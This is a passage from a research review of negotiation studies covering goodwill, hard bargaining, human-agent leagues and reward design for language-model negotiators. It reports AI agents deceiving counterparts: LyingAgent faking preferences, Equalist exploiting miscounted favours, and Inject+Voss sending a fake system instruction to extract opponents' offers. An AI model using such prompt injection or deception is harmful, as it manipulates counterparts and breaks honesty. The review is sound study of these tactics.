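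The experiment also doesn't test how behaviour becomes reputation. The researchers gave the novices a clear label, whereas a supplier has to hear about a buyer's conduct and believe it. Some researchers have suggested that behaviour strongly shapes the reputations of highly visible people but hardly affects those of less visible people. If so, a large retailer that negotiates with thousands of suppliers would have more to lose than a small firm that uses the same tactics.

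### Customers who stop buying

Very little of this research tracks whether real trading partners come back. For example, Townsend and colleagues found a slight preference for working with women again, but this finding is based on what students said they would do.

The best field evidence comes from retail. *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) reports a 28-month randomised experiment with more than 50,000 customers of a retailer. Customers who bought a product and later saw the same retailer selling it at a lower price went on to buy less from the firm. The effect was largest among its most valuable customers, who had bought most recently and paid the highest prices.

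Random assignment, the sample size and the use of actual purchases make this stronger evidence of lost business than any of the surveys. However, the customers accepted a posted price rather than negotiating, and a shopper can usually switch shops more easily than a supplier can replace a large buyer. The result applies most directly to a sales agent that charges customers different prices for the same product. If those who paid most find out what others paid, the firm may lose some of their later orders, but the original sale would still be scored as a success because of its high price.

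## What does goodwill cost, and when is it not worth the price?

A buyer often has to give something up today to earn a supplier's goodwill, which may benefit the buyer next quarter. How much the buyer gives up varies a great deal, because conceding on price is expensive and there are other ways to please a supplier.

### What hard bargaining wins

*Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) gives the clearest comparison of hard and soft bargaining. This meta-analysis pooled the results of 34 studies of distributive negotiations, in which the two sides divide a fixed amount. Hard bargainers concede late and little, if at all. Soft bargainers concede readily, sometimes before the other side has conceded anything, in the hope that it will follow. On average, hard bargainers got better terms, while soft bargainers left the other side with better feelings. The economic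 result has more evidence, with 135 measured effects compared with 30 for feelings.

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025), a later meta-analysis of 90 studies with 16,334 participants, examined one hard tactic, the ambitious first offer. Compared with a moderate opening, an ambitious one improved the terms of the deal by 1.14 standard deviations, a large effect. It also lowered the recipient's subjective value by 0.40 standard deviations and led to fewer deals. The larger gain in terms doesn't establish that the tactic is worthwhile, because a standard deviation of feeling has no fixed value in money.

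The lost deals are less of a problem for training, because a deal-level reward already counts them. Suppose an ambitious opening gets the buyer in the delivery example a price of 130 and a moderate one gets 145, so the buyer gains 70 instead of 55. Even if moderate openings always led to a deal, ambitious ones would be better on average as long as more than about 79% of them ended in agreement (55/70). An agent that receives 0 for failing to agree can learn this tradeoff, as Liu and colleagues' buyer did, but its reward doesn't reflect the harm done when a supplier is annoyed but still signs.

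That annoyance can outlast the negotiation. In two further experiments with 2,121 people, Petrowsky and colleagues found that anger largely explained why recipients of ambitious offers felt worse and broke off talks. The finance magazine CFO describes a study in which Bowles, Babcock and Lai paired 134 people as buyers and sellers. Sellers who faced the more deal-hungry buyers liked them less, were less willing to work with them again, and allocated them less money in a follow-up exercise.

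Hüffmeier and colleagues found that hard bargainers did best when the two sides could see each other, when the other side was male, when negotiators had instructions to maximise their own result, and when they knew the range of prices both sides could accept. In *Negotiation strategies*, a university press release about the research, Hüffmeier suggests that it is easier to signal dominance in person than by telephone or internet. AI agents that haggle in text can't meet face to face, and a buyer's agent rarely knows the supplier's costs, so hard bargaining may gain them less than the averages suggest.

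Soft bargainers earned most when they accurately matched the other side's concessions. Hüffmeier and colleagues had also expected soft bargaining to do better when a failed negotiation would be risky and costly, but it didn't. Fear of losing the deal is therefore a weak reason to bargain softly when price is the only issue. Petrowsky and colleagues found that both the benefits and the harms of first offers shrank when negotiations covered more issues.

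### How consideration can shrink the total

When price is the only issue, whatever a considerate buyer gives up goes to the supplier, but when there are several issues, consideration can leave both sides with less. Two people who care a lot about getting on may settle on the first terms that cause no friction, without finding out which issues matter most to each of them. Researchers call this relational accommodation. De Pauw (2010) explains in *Relational Orientation of Negotiators* that people who see themselves largely through their relationships may make decisions for both themselves and the relationship, so they look for solutions that preserve harmony.

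In the delivery example, the buyer gained 59 and the supplier 49 when they agreed to lower the price from 145 to 137 in exchange for payment within ten days. Suppose they instead meet halfway on both issues, with a price of 141 and payment within 35 days. If each day of earlier payment is worth the same amount, the buyer gains 57 and the supplier 47. Each is 2 worse off, even though the compromise looks fair and neither side had to press for anything.

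In one experiment, researchers had pairs of strangers negotiate over a job in a fictional company, which they described to some pairs as egalitarian and to others as hierarchical. Pairs in the egalitarian company left more of the possible joint gain unclaimed but ended with more of what the researchers called relational capital, such as trust and liking. A description of the company's culture was enough to produce both effects, since the pairs had no shared past to protect.

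In the same experiment, pairs of women reached lower joint outcomes than pairs of men, but that finding is from 2008. In The Persistent's *What If Women Aren't Actually Worse Negotiators?*, Townsend says women now achieve equivalent economic outcomes, so the better impressions they leave don't seem to hurt their results.

De Pauw's own study didn't find that valuing relationships lost negotiators points either. She measured how strongly 252 students defined themselves through relationships, then formed 126 pairs in which both scored high, both scored low, or one scored high and the other low. Each pair negotiated the repayment, warranty and delivery of a car. The students' orientation had no significant effect on the points they earned, though pairs who both scored low felt worse about the negotiation than mixed pairs. The study may have missed a small loss of points, partly because its groups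 weren't very different. The cutoff between high and low was 5.8 on a seven-point scale, so some students in the low group may still have cared a good deal about relationships.

Negotiators can also hurt themselves by being too considerate. *Negotiators who give too much* (Amanatullah, Morris and Curhan, 2008) linked unmitigated communion, a tendency to look after others while neglecting oneself, to anxiety about relationships and to economic costs, both when negotiators divide a fixed amount and when they could enlarge it. Someone who concedes out of anxiety may do so even when the relationship is not in danger or is worth nothing to the principal.

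### Why mixed pairs earned more

Another experiment suggests that the remedy is for one of the two negotiators to be harder to satisfy. Researchers recorded 108 negotiations between business students over a patent licence, in which the students could trade concessions on the fee, duration and royalty rate. They randomly assigned half of the students to care only about their own profit and the other half to maximise the two sides' joint profit. Students who did well at their assigned goal had a better chance of winning a tablet computer.

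The researchers then transcribed the recordings and coded what people said. The table shows the results for the 105 pairs that reached a deal. The relationship score adds the two partners' averages on the SVI's four relationship questions, so it runs from 2 to 14. The last three columns show how often each behaviour occurred per 100 speaking turns.

| Pair | Joint profit | Relationship score | Problem-solving | Contentious tactics | Relationship-building |
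|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperative | 4,482 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 11.0 |
| One of each | 4,726 | 10.1 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Both selfish | 4,484 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

Mixed pairs earned about 5% more than cooperative or selfish pairs, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. They got on about as well as cooperative pairs and better than selfish ones. The extra profit came with more problem-solving, such as exchanging information about what each side needed. Both members of a mixed pair did more of this than people paired with someone like themselves.

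According to the researchers, the selfish negotiator refused easy compromises, so the cooperative one had to look for a trade, and the cooperative one's manner drew the selfish one into helping. This fits an earlier meta-analysis, in which cooperative pairs earned more than selfish pairs only when the cooperative pairs were reluctant to yield. To find the best deal, cooperative negotiators seem to need a firm sense of what they want.

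Most of the extra money went to the selfish partner. Cooperative negotiators earned about the same whoever they faced, while selfish ones earned more against a cooperative partner. A principal who looks only at the present deal would therefore choose selfish instructions. If both principals do that, their negotiators earn no more than a cooperative pair would and end up with the worst relationship of any pairing.

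Some of the difference remained seven months later, when members of selfish pairs rated their wish to negotiate with the same person again at 4.37 out of 7, compared with 5.17 in mixed pairs and 5.62 in cooperative ones. The profit they had made didn't predict their answers. However, only 40% of the students replied, and their answers didn't commit them to negotiating again.

### Which behaviours cost money

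These recordings help separate behaviours that a label such as "nice" or "tough" would lump together. Problem-solving was associated with higher joint profit and better relations. Contentious tactics, such as threats and fixed positions, went with lower joint profit and worse relations, although they may win one side a larger share. Relationship-building was associated with better relations and no detectable drop in joint profit. Compromising went with lower profit. The researchers found no sign that it improved relations, but this was hard to test because all three kinds of pair compromised about equally often. The researchers assigned people's motives rather than their behaviour, so none of these links is certain to be causal.

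Friendly talk may do more harm when price is the only issue. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* covers such negotiations and states its finding in its title. Warmth can't increase the surplus when there are no trades to discover, and the other side may take it as a sign that the negotiator will give way.

*The Effects of Emotional Expressions in Negotiation*, by Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues, combined 64 studies and found that expressing negative emotions generally draws larger concessions from the other side but reduces trust. Many of the experiments on anger used programmed messages, which can't show how a whole negotiation between two people would turn out. When other researchers let two people negotiate freely and then carry out their deal, anger reduced trust and made them carry out the deal less well, and those who had expressed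 anger ended up with less.

A buyer that wants goodwill should therefore consider how it behaves before considering what it pays. The SVI research suggests that simply raising an offer may earn little goodwill, whereas asking what the supplier needs can improve the relationship and reveal a trade.

### When the relationship is worth money

Some tactics win money but damage the relationship, so a buyer has to know what the relationship is worth. In 2022, Hart and Schweitzer proposed a concept for this, the economic relevance of relational outcomes (ERRO). George Mason University's *How Negotiators Should Decide Whether to Play Nice or Rough* defines it as the extent to which the relationship changes the negotiator's final economic outcome by affecting the counterpart's behaviour after the negotiation.

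As a rough rule, hard bargaining pays when

gain on the terms > points of goodwill lost × money lost per point

The last quantity is a simple way to express ERRO. Suppose that pushing the price from 145 down to 130 lowers the supplier's SVI score by 1.5 points. The buyer gains 15, so it breaks even if each lost point costs it 10. This assumes every point costs the same, but a supplier might overlook a small slight and leave after a larger one.

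When someone buys a used car from a stranger, ERRO is close to zero. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Schweitzer describes a buyer who concedes slowly, shows anger, perhaps deceives the seller, and saves a couple of hundred dollars. The seller may be furious but can no longer affect the car. ERRO counts only the negotiator's own money, so it gives no reason to be honest with the stranger. A principal that cares about honesty has to require it separately.

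Hiring someone differs from buying a product because most of the value comes after the agreement. Schweitzer's example is an employer who finds out the least a new employee will accept, and later asks them to stay late or mentor a colleague. George Mason University's *Should you always negotiate?* (2023) draws the same contrast between buying a barbecue grill and hiring a babysitter, caterer or contractor. When the economic relevance of relational outcomes (ERRO) is high, Hart recommends asking questions, showing empathy and making concessions, or even not negotiating at all.

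Hart and Schweitzer tested whether people adjust to ERRO. In one experiment, participants acted as bosses and negotiated a salary with a new sales employee. Some bosses' payoffs depended on the employee's effort, while others' depended on luck. Bosses whose payoffs depended on effort rated the relationship as more important and bargained less aggressively, sometimes agreeing to a higher salary than they had to. This restraint benefited them, because employees worked much less for aggressive bosses.

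ERRO can be high only if the relationship changes what the counterpart does, and that in turn changes what the negotiator earns. Replacing effort with luck removed the second condition, since a resentful employee could slack off without reducing the boss's payoff. The bosses also knew what their payoff depended on, while a real buyer has to work it out. A procurement agent given the same instructions for buying catalogue chairs and a cleaning contract could concede too much on the chairs or bargain too hard on the cleaning.

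The contract can also change ERRO. Mislin, Campagna and Bottom's *After the deal* reports two laboratory studies of employment contracts. In the first, people carried out the agreement more vigorously when informal talk had built trust, and when the contract included a large enough payment that depended on results. A buyer that can specify and check good work may therefore be able to pay for it directly and rely less on goodwill. It can't easily pay for candour this way, because candour is hard to check.

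Public ratings, by contrast, raise ERRO. Schweitzer points out that Airbnb and Uber have made one-off deals matter for later ones, because a guest who never returns can still leave a review. Repeated dealings with the same counterpart also raise ERRO, and the increase depends on how likely and valuable the later deals are.

The economic relevance of relational outcomes (ERRO) can differ between the two sides of a deal. A customer may want a warm relationship with a dry cleaner so that delicate clothes get special care. If the price is fixed, the dry cleaner may gain nothing from the relationship and have no reason to bargain gently.

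### Weakness or investment?

Talk of relationships is sometimes an excuse for weak negotiating, as a sceptical principal may suspect. Soft bargainers get worse terms on average, and people who concede too much out of anxiety lose out. The important question is whether the softness responds to the stakes. The bosses who eased off when effort mattered were investing, while an anxious negotiator may concede to everyone. Liu and colleagues' untrained model looks more like the anxious negotiator, because it gave way to a simulated seller that could never return the favour.

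A relational approach can also earn more money in the current deal. According to Columbia Business School, Ponce de Leon's research team coded nine seasons of pitches on the television show Shark Tank and ran experiments on distributive negotiations. Women tended to do better than men when they had weak alternatives to a deal, which the researchers attribute to a greater focus on rapport. The advantage faded when alternatives were strong. An applicant with no other job offer has little leverage, so building rapport may be the best option.

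The opposite mistake is to assume that good relationships are always worthwhile. The size of the service sector is a poor guide to ERRO, although Schweitzer cites services' 80% share of the US economy when arguing that most negotiations are unlike buying a used car. A mobile phone plan is a service, but the provider won't give a customer a weaker signal for haggling. Buying a physical part can have high ERRO if a late delivery would stop a factory.

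Standard goods aren't always low in ERRO either. *What is a relationship worth?* used a large buyer's choices in online procurement auctions to estimate how much more the buyer would pay suppliers with which it had a stronger history. The parts were close to commodities, where one would expect relationships to matter least. But a buyer's willingness to pay for a relationship doesn't prove that it gets its money's worth. It may be paying for reliable deliveries, or its staff may prefer people they know.

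Even when ERRO is high, a concession is worth making only if the counterpart responds to it. In the patent negotiations, cooperative students helped create extra profit, but their selfish partners kept most of it. A supplier may likewise accept a generous price, assume the buyer is inexperienced, and deliver no better than it otherwise would have.

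## Do good relations help AI negotiators too?

Goodwill benefits an AI negotiator only if the other side notices the agent's behavior and responds to it. A person might see no point in rewarding or punishing a program, and an AI counterpart may have no feelings to hurt. Researchers first studied this by having people bargain several times against simple programs, and later by having language models bargain against each other.

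### Three deals with the same person

In 2017 the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest between research teams' bargaining programs, added a league in which the programs negotiated with people. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes that first contest, a single ten-minute negotiation. The top scorer, LyingAgent, pretended to want the same items as the person so that it could "concede" things that were nearly worthless to it. The runner-up, Agent Cena, opened by demanding 90% of the total value and made aggressive remarks. They beat the organisers' baseline agent, which made fair offers and showed only positive emotions, by 9.6 and 6.9 points. People liked the baseline better than any of the submitted agents, but there was only one deal to make, so being disliked didn't hurt an agent's results.

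The 2018 league gave people a chance to respond. In *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019), each person negotiated three times in a row with the same agent, for seven minutes each time. A deal divided 14 items of four kinds. Both sides most wanted the kind with the most items, but they valued some of the others differently, so they could gain by trading. Ten teams entered, and each agent negotiated online with about 25 people in the United States, who could win small prizes for scoring well. People made offers, chose messages from a menu and sent emojis.

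After each deal, people answered three questions on a seven-point scale: how satisfied they were with the agreement, how much they liked their opponent, and whether they would negotiate with it again. Over the three deals, this gave each agent a likeability score between 3 and 21. The organisers awarded prizes only for an agent's total points across all three deals. They reasoned that an agent people disliked after the first deal would earn fewer points in the next two, so the total would already reflect the effect of likeability.

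The winner, Equalist, earned 89.7 points on average, compared with 72.8 for the baseline and 77.0 for the average agent. The best-liked agent, Glinda, focused on being friendly and scored 17.7 for likeability, while the least-liked scored 12.2. The further an agent finished ahead of the person, the less the person liked it. People also liked an agent more when the two sides' combined points were higher.

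These two patterns interacted. People disliked an agent that took most of the gain, but only when the pair had found a good trade. Mell and colleagues are inconsistent about pairs that hadn't, reporting in their results that winners were better liked and in their discussion that winning and being liked were not linked. They suggest that people who miss a trade may not realise they are losing, or may mind an unequal split less when nobody has enlarged the total.

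Part of the tradeoff between winning and being liked comes from the questionnaire, because one of its three questions asks about satisfaction with the agreement, which will tend to be lower when the agent has taken more. We also can't tell from the correlation whether winning made agents disliked or whether disliked agents bargained in ways that won.

### How Equalist came out ahead

Equalist traded favours between deals. In the first negotiation, it offered the person very good terms in exchange for very good terms for itself next time. It claimed those terms in the second negotiation and bargained hard in the third.

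Equalist seems to have lost very little by doing the favour. It earned 24.5 points in the first deal, close to the average agent's 24.8. In the second it earned 36.1, compared with an average of 26.7. Judging by its total, it earned about 29 in the third, when the average was 25.9. The average agent is an imperfect guide to what Equalist would have earned without the favour, but Equalist's gain in the second deal is far larger than any plausible loss in the first.

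Mell and colleagues think people understood that they owed a favour but lost track of how much. They therefore gave back more than they had received, so favour trading could be used to exploit people. The lopsided deals didn't seem to make Equalist less popular. Each deal mostly consisted of one side giving way to the other, so the pair rarely created the kind of joint gain that people resented an agent for taking.

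Equalist could bargain hard in the third deal because the contest ended there, and anyone who felt cheated could not retaliate. In business, a supplier that checked its records and found it had lost out could raise its price next quarter. The three deals show that people return favours to a program, but not whether they would keep doing so after working out who had gained more.

### Asking for a favour and returning it

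An earlier experiment separated the effect of promising a favour from the effect of returning one. *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2015) reports on 167 people who each negotiated five times with an agent. In the first four rounds, the agent made a single offer, which the person could accept or refuse. The table shows the points at stake.

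| Round and offer | If the person accepts | If the person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3: the agent wants a favour | Person 1, agent 32 | Person 2, agent 8 |
| 2 and 4: the agent returns it | Person 32, agent 1 | Person 8, agent 2 |
| 2 and 4: the agent doesn't return it | Person 4, agent 8 | Person 8, agent 2 |

Someone who judges each round separately should refuse the first offer, because 2 points are better than 1. But refusing in both rounds 1 and 2 leaves each side with only 10 points, while granting a favour and accepting one in return gives each side 33.

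Two of the agent's four versions asked for the favour in words, promising "I'll really owe you one", and the other two used neutral language. Within each pair, one version made the generous offer in rounds 2 and 4 and the other didn't. Among the 73 people who accepted the first offer, those who had heard the request for a favour were more likely to complete a second exchange in rounds 3 and 4. People who had granted a favour and received a poor offer in return were much less likely to accept in round 3.

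The payoffs show why an agent needs to look beyond the current deal. In round 2, returning the favour as promised earns the agent 1 point, while a poor offer earns it 2 even if the person refuses. Breaking the promise therefore gives the agent 34 points over the first two rounds instead of 33, so a reward based on each deal alone would favour breaking it every time. But if the person then refuses everything, the agent gets 10 points from rounds 3 and 4, when it could have had another 33.

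In the fifth round, the person made the offer and the agent accepted whatever it was. People who had heard the favour language found better trades, worth 25.0 points in total compared with 22.2 for those who hadn't, even if the agent had never kept its word. Mell and colleagues think talk of favours had drawn people's attention to possible tradeoffs. However, agents received more points for themselves in this round if they had made generous offers earlier.

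The researchers recruited 269 people and dropped 102 who failed checks on their attention or understanding, so the results describe careful participants. The game also made the value of each favour unusually clear, whereas a supplier that rushes an order rarely knows whether this helped the buyer a lot or a little.

### A tournament of instructions

The agents in these studies followed rules written by programmers. Language models can generate any message, and they increasingly bargain with each other. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied such bargaining with a tournament at MIT. People from around the world wrote prompts for a negotiating agent, tested them in practice negotiations and submitted their best one. The final round had 197 entrants, and every agent negotiated with every other.

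The agents negotiated the sale of a chair, where price was the only issue, and then a rental contract and a job offer, where they could trade concessions. Including a preliminary round, they completed about 180,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the prompts and from chance. After each negotiation, the counterpart agent filled in the SVI questionnaire.

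Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised warmth, which meant being friendly and showing a nonjudgmental understanding of the other side's needs. One researcher rated some of the prompts separately as a check. The researchers then related each agent's results to its warmth and its dominance, or assertiveness.

Counterparts gave warm agents higher ratings in all kinds of negotiation. In the rental and job negotiations, warm agents also earned more points for themselves and created more value for the two sides together, mainly because they reached more deals. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in agreement, warm agents earned less than cold ones and no longer created significantly more joint value. Dominant agents claimed more once they had a deal.

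A warm agent can earn less per deal and still score higher overall, because an agent that failed to reach a deal in the rental and job negotiations received only 500 of a possible 3,500 points. Suppose a warm agent closes 95% of its negotiations at an average of 1,900 points, while a cold one closes 80% at an average of 2,000. Including the failures, the warm agent averages 1,830 points and the cold one 1,700.

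Conceding more may be only part of the reason warm agents earned less per deal. All the agents faced nearly the same opponents, so the extra deals that warm agents closed were probably with the toughest ones. Those deals would lower a warm agent's average even if it conceded no more to the other opponents than a cold agent would have.

A deal-level reward already counts failed negotiations, so it can train an agent to be warm enough to keep the other side talking. The tournament is therefore good evidence that warmth works as a bargaining tactic, but not that an agent needs a separate reward for the relationship.

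### Warm and demanding

Some of the most successful agents combined warmth with a firm interest in the terms. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one named Therapist 2.0, whose prompt put rapport above everything else and told it "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist." The prompt also told it to use what it learned from listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming and creating value, and leaving its counterparts satisfied. This resembles the mixed pairs in the patent negotiations, except that here one agent was both friendly and unwilling to settle for an easy compromise.

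Its opposite, The Art of the Deal, had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it made few good deals.

Careful preparation may have mattered as much as manner. The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, the importance of each issue and its walkaway limits before every negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the prompt that earned the most in the rental and job negotiations used this kind of planning, and counterparts rated it second-highest of all the agents.

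Another agent, Inject+Voss, did well by tricking its counterparts. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from the opening one to the best and final, and falsely assuring them that it wouldn't see the answer. Many complied. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for counterpart ratings. Most of its advantage would disappear against people, who would probably recognise the trick.

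Several features of the tournament limit how far its results on warmth apply. People wrote their own prompts, so those who wrote warm ones may also have written better prompts in other ways, and the main analysis adjusted only for dominance. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model even in 2024, partly because it followed prompts closely. Newer models may react differently to a friendly or hostile counterpart. The tournament also relied on prompts, which only tell a model how to behave, whereas reinforcement learning can change its behaviour in ways that no one specified.

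Jared Curhan, one of the researchers and the lead developer of the SVI, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however it is treated. Many of a large retailer's suppliers are in that position. A cold agent could close most of its deals with them, and the retailer would see any harm only in what the suppliers did afterwards.

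Aggressive bargaining can also succeed when a rejected offer does little harm. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading language models and custom-built statistical agents in bargaining games with more than two players. The statistical agents earned the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. In a game with several players, an agent may be able to try someone else after a refusal, whereas in the MIT tournament a failed negotiation was over. A buyer may likewise be able to try another supplier, unless it depends on a single one.

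### Do AI agents and people give the same ratings?

An AI counterpart can fill in a questionnaire after every practice negotiation at almost no cost. If its answers matched people's, developers could learn how an agent makes people feel without recruiting human participants. Vaccaro and colleagues began to test this by having 259 people complete 1,550 negotiations against the tournament's agents and then answer the SVI. People's scores correlated with AI agents' scores at 0.54.

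That is a substantial correlation, and it suggests that warmth towards an AI counterpart has something in common with warmth towards a person. But one set of scores accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the other, so an agent could please AI raters a good deal more than it pleases people, or the reverse.

The figure also doesn't show whether people and AI counterparts rated the same agents highest, which a developer would want to know. The researchers plotted one point for each person, not one for each agent. There were only about eight human negotiations per agent, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking would need at least 100. They were still collecting data when they reported the result.

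A person who enjoyed a negotiation may return or work harder, although the link is imperfect. An AI agent's answers to the SVI don't predict whether it will do either unless someone has built it to act on them. When a supplier uses an AI negotiator, the ratings that matter most to the buyer may come from the staff who read the agreement and carry it out.

### The model or its instructions?

The MIT tournament could only compare prompts, because every agent used the same model. Project Deal, the market among Anthropic's employees, allows a comparison of models as well as prompts. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used the stronger model, Opus. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker one, Haiku.

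Participants with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold at an average price of $24.18 to Haiku agents and $18.63 to other Opus agents.

Instructions about bargaining style made no detectable difference. Some participants asked for a friendly agent, while one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for those prices, the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were no more likely to sell their items, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

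This is compatible with the MIT results. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the participants chose their own instructions, and with 69 people a modest effect of style would be easy to miss. A passing remark in a ten-minute interview is also a weaker influence than a prompt refined over several days to win a contest. The market was friendly too, since the participants were colleagues spending money they had received for the purpose.

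Nothing in the results suggests that a friendly style cost people money, so the participant who wanted to seem nice to his coworkers had little reason to regret it. It is harder to tell whether an aggressive style lost people any goodwill, because Anthropic's findings on instructions cover only sales and prices. Fairness ratings were nearly identical for the two models, Opus and Haiku, but they were not compared across bargaining styles. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

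People who can't tell that their own agent did badly are unlikely to resent the agent that beat it. A strong model may therefore be able to win better terms from a weak one without losing goodwill, at least until someone compares prices. The retail experiment with more than 50,000 customers shows that such comparisons can damage goodwill.

In Project Swap, the later book market, the agents' main handicap was how little they knew about their principals. For one-off sales, a principal may gain more from a stronger model or a fuller briefing than from choosing between a tough and a friendly style.

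### When agents remember

Relationships depend on memory, but every negotiation in the MIT tournament was a one-off, and agents had no memory of how a counterpart had behaved before. The results therefore show how warmth affects a language model during a conversation, but not whether the effect lasts into the next one.

People remember an insult without trying to, but a language model starts each conversation with only its training and whatever the software supplies, which might be the full transcript of the last deal, a short summary or nothing. How a supplier's agent responds to a buyer next quarter therefore depends partly on what the supplier chooses to store. If the supplier keeps only prices and delivery dates, the record won't show the buyer's courtesy, but it might show a broken promise about order volumes. If the supplier keeps whole transcripts, the agent could use every remark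 against the buyer, and it could also add up favours more accurately than the people who faced Equalist.

Vaccaro and colleagues consider two possibilities for agents with memory. The advantages of warmth might grow as trust builds, or an agent might do best by switching between warmth and dominance from one deal to the next. Equalist switched between deals with people, and succeeded partly because they miscounted. To test this with language models, researchers could have the same two agents negotiate twice and vary only whether the second agent receives a transcript of the first deal or starts the second with a blank memory. If warmth improved the second deal only with the transcript, the gain would have to come from the relationship. Simply comparing warm and cold agents over two deals couldn't show this, because warmth already helps agents reach agreement with counterparts they have never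 met.

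## What goes wrong when an AI negotiator is rewarded for each deal alone?

Rewarding an agent for one deal can teach it to be warm enough to keep the other side talking, but it can also teach it habits that lose money or goodwill. Some of these habits hurt the principal immediately, because the agent fails to reach a deal or signs one it should have refused. Others hurt the counterpart, and they harm the principal only if the counterpart reacts after the scoring has stopped.

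### What current scores count

Developers disagree about what a failed negotiation or a bad deal should earn. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, gave their agents no reward for either. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) does the same in one of its environments, where any agreement worse than the agent's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA) earns 0. *The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous conference submission, adds a penalty for poor deals.

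| Training set-up | Acceptable deal | Deal below the agent's limit | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Share of the surplus, up to 1 | Negative, down to −1 | 0 |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Share of the surplus, up to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Iterative Policy Optimization* | Points divided by 50, up to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *The Art of Saying No*, tasks with several items | Share of the best possible result, up to 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
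| Tabacof and Joglekar | Position between worst and best contract, 0 to 1 | No limit set | −0.3 |

None of these formulas rewards the agent for what the counterpart gets or for anything that happens after the deal. Tests of finished agents are nearly as narrow. Few cover a series of deals in which each one changes the two sides' alternatives in the next. *The Art of Saying No* says that no current evaluation does, including its own, which is slightly too strong. The 2018 human-agent league added up points over three deals with the same person, and some long-running business simulations have a model deal with suppliers repeatedly.

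Even within a single deal, an agent's ranking can depend on the score used. Bergemann and colleagues had five models bargain over 600 products in every combination of buyer and seller, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals in both roles. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) repeats the university's description of the results as "some of the clearest answers yet" about which system comes out ahead, but only first place is clear. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on surplus, with 72.6%, but last on deals closed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst buyer on both measures, yet as a seller it closed 94.9% of its deals, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

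o3 looks much worse when measured by how often its counterpart accepted a loss. For a third of the products, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal meant a loss for somebody. When o3 was the buyer, its counterpart accepted a loss in 5% of these negotiations, compared with 0.4% or less for every other buyer. GPT-4.1 accepted a loss 11.5% of the time against o3. These models are old now, but the same problem appears in newer tests. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, Liu and colleagues' trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.41, more than twice the next best, but it reached agreement only 75% of the time, ranking sixth of seven buyers. An untrained GPT-5.4 buyer reached agreement 91% of the time. A factory that can't run without a part it is buying might prefer the untrained model.

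### Agents that never learn to compromise

An agent gains nothing by learning to concede if its practice partner agrees to almost anything. Lewis and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Deal or No Deal?*, an early attempt to train negotiators by reinforcement learning. They collected text chats in which people divided books, hats and balls, each with private point values, and trained a model to imitate them. They then trained one copy of the model to score more points by negotiating with a second, fixed copy. About 80% of the human chats had ended in agreement, so the fixed copy also tended to agree.

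*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a negotiation between an agent trained to maximize its reward from each deal alone and a fixed copy. The copy valued the only hat at 7 points, each ball at 1 and the books at nothing. It accepted the two books, which left the trained agent with 8 points out of 10 and the copy with 0. When two copies of the trained agent met, they kept repeating their demands and averaged 2.2 points between them, compared with 13.1 for two agents trained with a fairer reward.

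To learn how people would judge such agents, Chawla and colleagues trained six versions and had each negotiate with about 100 people. Some versions were rewarded only for their own points. Others had three quarters of any gap between the two sides' points subtracted from their reward, so an 8–0 split in their favor earned them 2 and a 6–6 split earned them 6. The researchers also varied the partner used in training. A training negotiation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and neither side got any points. The table shows three of the six versions.

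| Reward | Practice partner | No deal | Agent's points | Person's points | Liking, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Agreeable copy | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 | 2.93 |
| Own points | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 | 3.50 |
| Own points, less a penalty for inequality | Agreeable copy | 5.2% | 5.99 | 5.72 | 3.87 |

The standard selfish agent, in the first row, averaged 6.96 points when it reached a deal, compared with 6.32 for the fair agent. But people walked away from it more often, so selfishness brought the principal no statistically significant gain in overall score. People who faced selfish agents also earned less on average and liked them less.

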